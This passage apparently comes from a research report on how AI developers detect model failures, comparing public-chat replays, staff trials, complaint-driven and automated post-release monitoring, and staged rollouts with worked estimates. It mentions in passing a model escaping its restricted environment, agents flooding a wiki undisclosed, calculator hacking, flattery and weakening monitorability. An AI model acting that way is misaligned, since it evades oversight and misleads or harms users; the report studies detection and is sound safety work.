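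Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that WildChat even reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the real rate. The average error was about 37 times larger for behaviours connected with agents' work than for the rest. That is unsurprising, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting.

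Outsiders also can't usually read a model's full reasoning. In the main paper, hiding this reasoning from the graders raised the average error on misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

Sheahan and Carroll then replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts on 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model judge the answers. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditor, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. The researchers could not tell whether the WildChat test had detected signs of serious misalignment or whether Petri's scores mostly reflect ordinary faults.

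No outside group appears to have published a replication of Deployment Simulation. Anyone can repeat the WildChat replays, but only a developer can check the forecasts against the private conversations that follow a release.

### The same failures in a replay and a staff trial

Suppose a company replays 1.2 million randomly chosen public messages, the same number as in the hypothetical staff trial, and its graders catch 60% of the failures they are set up to find. As before, 5% of failures in the staff trial reach the developers.

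| Failure type | Chance that staff report it | Chance that graders catch it in the replay |
|---|---|---|
| Invented sources, in 1 of 1,000 uses of any kind | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| Bad advice in 1 of 1,000 messages about relationships | 3% | over 99.99% |
| The payroll failure, which affects 1 user in 100,000 | 2.6% | 51% |
| Help with the crime, in 1 of 5 million messages | 1.2% | 13% |

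The replay does better on the payroll failure partly because 1.2 million random messages come mostly from different users, rather than from 3,000 employees.

The right-hand column drops sharply if no grader is looking for the failure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company took severe incidents from real staff use, removed the relevant category from its monitor's instructions and reran the monitor. It still rated 95% of the incidents at least 2 on a severity scale from 0 to 4, but fewer than half 3 or above. Human reviewers mainly read transcripts rated 3 or 4. In the later replay for GPT-6 Astra, levels 1 and 2 covered 13.6% of tasks, or about 7,400, so a new kind of severe failure could easily end up among thousands of cases that people seldom read. OpenAI is working on ways to pick out unusual cases from the lower levels.

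In a replay, nobody responds to the candidate model's answer. An employee testing the model, by contrast, may ask for more after a flattering answer, and the conversation can get worse from there. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve OpenAI's forecasts, but its graders judged only the final answer, so they were poorly suited to finding harm that builds up over a conversation. OpenAI separately tests mental health conversations with simulated users who react to the model's replies, though it designs those users to be difficult rather than typical.

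Long agent sessions raise a similar problem, because the older model chose every step up to the point where the replay begins. The OpenAI model that escaped its restricted environment spent an hour looking for a way out. To reproduce that, a simulator would probably have had to invent the weakness the model exploited. Past conversations also contain few requests for things the old model couldn't do, and none that depend on a product that didn't exist yet. Employees can give a new model harder work in the actual software on the first day.

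A company can also use staff reports to decide what to look for in a replay. After an employee reports one flattering answer, the developers can write a grader for that kind of flattery. If it occurs in one public message in 10,000, a replay of 200,000 messages should contain about 20 cases. If the grader finds 20, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would be about 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 6,500, before allowing for errors in the simulation and the grader.

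## What monitoring finds after release

Once a model is public, its developers no longer have to simulate users or guess the mix of uses. If one in 100,000 of OpenAI's billion users converts old payroll software, about 10,000 people do this work, and some of them would meet the payroll failure on the first day. The developers still have to find out about it, and users deal with the consequences until they do.

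### Where the evidence comes from

Users' complaints can reveal a kind of problem nobody was looking for. When Claude Code got worse in 2026, Anthropic credited its repairs to people who sent feedback from inside the program or posted specific, reproducible examples online. But complaints come only from people who noticed something and cared enough to write, and they can continue after a repair. Fortune (2026) quoted a user who had found Claude Code "barely usable" for the past couple of days, though Anthropic had fixed all three faults by then. That user may have met a different fault or just had a run of bad answers.

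A thumbs-up or thumbs-down takes one click, so ratings are easier to collect than complaints. But ratings don't identify what went wrong, and the GPT-4o update showed that they can reward flattery.

Automated reading of conversations can find problems that users don't notice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes a privacy-preserving analysis of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and about one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. Developers can use these figures to decide where to look, but neither is a failure rate, because vulnerability describes the person and potential harm may not happen. Software development made up about 40% of the interactions and carried very little of this risk, so employees who mostly write code would see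 few of the risky conversations.

Outside researchers rely mainly on what models leave in public. In September 2026, a team led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode.

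A bad answer in a private chat leaves no such trace, so outsiders need the developer's help to study it. Anthropic has given this help to groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR. Each group designed its own study of about 250,000 conversations and received aggregate findings, according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*. Anthropic reviewed the findings before sharing them and removed descriptions of how users had got round its safeguards. That's a sensible precaution, but it stops outsiders from using this data to check how well the safeguards work.

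Companies also publish incident reports. Later in September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company will investigate and disclose such behaviour, and came with six reports from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the company was also introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally. Other developers can learn about a type of failure from an incident report. But voluntary reports cover only what the company has found and decided to publish, so these six don't show how often such failures happen.

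### Using the user's reaction as a clue

OpenAI has tried to find failures from the way people respond to them. For *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had reasoning models, called AI judges, search past ChatGPT conversations for ones in which the user's mood got worse. The judges didn't need a list of failure types to look for. They considered whether ChatGPT had done anything wrong that might explain the change, quoted their evidence, and rated the severity of each problem from 0 to 7. They then grouped similar problems to show patterns.

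Conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's Model Spec. Some of the examples would be very unlikely to come up in a staff trial. One user had just felt a strong earthquake and asked where its centre was. ChatGPT relied on out-of-date sources and confidently described a different earthquake, then insisted that there was no evidence of a recent one in the user's area. Another user, who was clearly distressed, wanted help rewriting a message begging someone for a gift card. Such requests are common in romance scams, and ChatGPT had earlier advised against asking for money, but it wrote the message anyway.

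In a third case, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete selected data, but didn't make clear whether to delete certain cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking which the user meant or suggesting a backup, and the user lost all their data. An engineer in a staff trial might well make the same request, but would be more likely to read the code before running it. The judge could recognise the failure because the user came back and described the damage.

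A twofold difference is useful for deciding what to read first, but it leaves most violations elsewhere. If the mood worsens in a share $f$ of conversations, and these are twice as likely as the others to contain a violation, their share of all the conversations with violations is

$$\frac{2f}{2f+(1-f)}=\frac{2f}{1+f}.$$

Sheahan doesn't give $f$. If $f$ were 5%, these conversations would include only 9.5% of all conversations with violations. The method is also bad at detecting flattery, because flattery tends to improve the user's mood, at least at first.

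Stronger models were better judges. On a test set of real conversations and red-team attempts, GPT-5 outperformed the older reasoning model o3, which outperformed the still older o1, both at finding real problems without raising false alarms and at matching human experts' severity ratings. The test set contained more bad behaviour than ordinary traffic does, so false alarms would be a bigger problem in practice than these results suggest. Sheahan also found that the judges could detect known differences between models from conversations alone, such as GPT-5 being less chatty than GPT-4o and making fewer untrue statements. This is a reasonable check on the method, but it doesn't show how many unknown problems the judges missed.

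Having a reasoning model read every conversation would be expensive. OpenAI has since described LASER, a method that uses simple, cheap classifiers to choose the data most worth giving to a reasoning model.

### How long detection has taken

Developers find outages quickly because the software returns errors. At 17:23 UTC on June 16, 2026, about 10% of requests to Claude's Sonnet and Opus models began to fail. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) shows that the company was investigating by 17:29. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) records another outage in September, which the company was investigating seven minutes after the errors began.

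Finding a fault takes much longer when the model still answers but the answers are worse. In August 2025, three faults in the systems that run Claude began to damage some of its replies. One sent requests to servers set up for much longer conversations, and another sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English text. Users started complaining in early August. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the first complaints were hard to tell from normal variation in feedback, so the company began to investigate only in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

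The table compares these cases with the failures of GPT-4o and Claude Code described earlier. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) gives the dates for the misrouted requests.

| Failure | What users saw | Time from start to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude outage, September 2026 | Error messages | 80 minutes |
| Claude outage, June 2026 | Error messages | 2 hours |
| Brevity instruction in Claude Code, 2026 | Slightly worse code | 4 days |
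| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Flattery | about 5 days |
| Deletion bug in Claude Code, 2026 | Forgetfulness, repetition | 15 days |
| Misrouted Claude requests, 2025 | Worse answers to some requests | 30 days |
| Lower effort in Claude Code, 2026 | Less intelligent answers | 34 days |

Anthropic lowered the effort setting on purpose, so the 34 days measure how long it took to reverse that decision. It found the effect of the brevity instruction within four days partly because it was already investigating complaints about the other two changes. Because the three changes in Claude Code affected different users at different times, their combined effect looked like a vague, general decline.

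In all five cases where answers got worse, users' complaints either revealed the problem or started the investigation that did. But the sample is biased, because a company has little reason to publish a long account of a fault it found and fixed before anyone complained.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) comes closest to a proper count. People reported 38.3% of the incidents involving generative AI, and automated monitors detected the rest. The study counts engineers and customers together, so customers reported at most 38.3%. But users often reported the incidents in which the model returned invalid output, which most resemble the failures this report covers. Monitoring of the generative AI services was also less varied, with about 26 different monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors detected, compared with 74 for other cloud services.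 About 11% of the alarms were false.

### The cost of waiting

Suppose the developers act once they have $k$ reports of a failure type, and each failure has a chance $d$ of reaching them. They will need about $k/d$ failures to get that many reports. If the model produces $F$ failures a day and investigation and repair take $T$ days, another $FT$ occur in that time. The total is

$$\frac{k}{d}+FT.$$

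A failure that occurs once in 100,000 messages would occur 25,000 times a day at ChatGPT's 2025 volume. If one in five users who encounter it notice it, and 1% of those report it, then $d$, the share of failures reported, is 0.2%. If the developers act after 50 reports and take five days to fix the problem, users would encounter about 25,000 failures before the developers act and another 125,000 during the repair.

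The number of reports needed to detect a new failure depends on how many other complaints arrive, so sorting complaints well can help more than collecting more of them. Suppose the developers in this example get 10,000 unrelated complaints a day as well as the 50 reports of the new failure. Even if the unrelated complaints vary only by chance, their daily number has a standard deviation of 100, so an extra 50 won't stand out. Over $D$ days the extra reports add up to $50D$, while the standard deviation grows only to $100\sqrt{D}$. The extra reports reach three standard deviations after 36 days, when there are 1,800 of them. If the developers first sort complaints by subject, and only 1% of the unrelated ones look like the new failure, 18 reports are enough and arrive in about nine hours.

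In a staged release, the company gives the model to a small share of users first. This is often a good idea, but its benefit is limited if the company relies on complaints. With 1% of users, the failure occurs 250 times a day and produces one report every two days. The developers still need 50 reports, which still requires 25,000 failures and now takes 100 days. If the company stops waiting after two weeks and releases the model to everyone, it will have only about seven reports, and the total number of failures will be the same as without the first stage.

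With automated reading, the share of failures that monitoring catches, $d$, depends on the size of the release. Suppose the company can afford to have a grader read 25 million messages a day, and the grader catches 60% of the failures it reads. In a full release, the grader reads 1% of messages, so $d$ is 0.6%. In a release to 1% of users, it reads every message they send, so $d$ is 60%.

| Release and source of reports | Failures before detection | Failures during repair | Total | Days until repaired |
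|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, complaints | 25,000 | 125,000 | 150,000 | 6 |
| 1% until detection, complaints | 25,000 | 1,250 | 26,250 | 105 |
| 1% for two weeks, then everyone, complaints | 25,000 | 125,000 | 150,000 | 20 |
| Everyone, grader | 8,300 | 125,000 | 133,300 | 5.3 |
| 1%, grader | 83 | 1,250 | 1,333 | 5.3 |

With the grader, staged release cuts the total by 99% and takes no longer to detect the problem.

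False alarms reduce the benefit but don't remove it. If the grader wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, it produces 25,000 false alarms a day alongside the 150 real failures it catches. Detection by the same three-standard-deviation test would then take ten days, and the total would rise to 3,750. The company would also need to know how many false alarms to expect, which it could estimate by running the grader on answers to users who still have the old model.

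One of the faults in 2025 resembled an accidental staged release, in that a small share of users had the problem first. According to an outside summary, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, the misrouting at first affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The share stayed low for weeks, then reached 16% on August 31, after Anthropic changed how it spread traffic across its servers. Unlike in a planned stage, Anthropic didn't know which users were affected, so it couldn't compare them with everyone else.

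### Failures that make a staged release unacceptable

Even if the developers hear about every failure and act on the first report, one failure has to happen first. That does little harm when the failure is a wrong date or a clumsy reply, but the first failure may be a disaster, such as an agent wiping a hospital's records or a model giving someone the missing step for a biological weapon. If a company with a billion users releases a model to only 1% of them at first, that is still 10 million people. They bear the risk for everybody else, and may not know that they have the new model.

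Misuse is especially hard to catch this way. In the earlier example, the model gives help with a crime once in 5 million public messages, which is five times a day in a 1% stage. The person who gets the help has no reason to complain, so the number of failures before detection, $k/d$, could be very large. Rolling back the model afterwards doesn't remove the instructions from people who already have them.

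A user whose files disappear will probably complain at once, which makes $d$ high, but fixing the system doesn't bring the files back. Slow harms, such as emotional dependence, can go unnoticed in a two-week stage, as they do in a staff trial, and a later rollback may be hard on users who have come to rely on the model.

Staged release therefore works best for failures that are fairly mild and easy to undo. A developer has to look for catastrophic failures before release, or block them as they happen.

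### What developers cannot read

Privacy rules limit how quickly developers can investigate. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that its internal controls restrict when engineers can look at users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback. In 2025 this kept engineers from seeing the conversations they needed to reproduce the faults. Anthropic's evaluations didn't help much either, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The privacy controls are worth having, since people tell chatbots about their health and marriages, but they make it more important that users submit feedback.

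Automated reading reduces this problem because a model can read the conversations and show people only a summary. But it still doesn't cover every user. OpenAI's study of users' reactions included only people whose settings let the company use their conversations to improve its models. People who discuss sensitive subjects may be more likely to turn that setting off, so the study may have missed some of the conversations that matter most.

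Developers often see even less of what happens when businesses use their models. Under Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, commercial customers, not Anthropic, control the personal data in their conversations. When OpenAI detects possible misalignment, it can alert businesses that build its models into their own software. The alert identifies the request and may give a category of concern, but it doesn't include a transcript. OpenAI says the reason can be blank, including for customers whose data it doesn't retain. The customer has to find the affected work in its own records. Even if OpenAI has paused further requests, the customer must check whether the agent stopped and what it had already done.

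If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor its use. The developer can publish a repaired version but can't make people switch to it. For some users $T$ has no limit, and a staged release offers no protection after the weights are out.

Monitoring may also get less effective where developers do have access. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (December 2026) reported that many of the properties that help overseers catch a model doing something undesirable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. The UK AI Security Institute had tracked these properties in its tests before release. In the formula above, if a monitor catches half as many failures, twice as many occur before anyone acts. A company that plans to rely on monitoring after release should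 therefore measure $d$ again for each new model, for example by planting failures in the traffic, rather than assume the monitor will work as well as it did on the last one.
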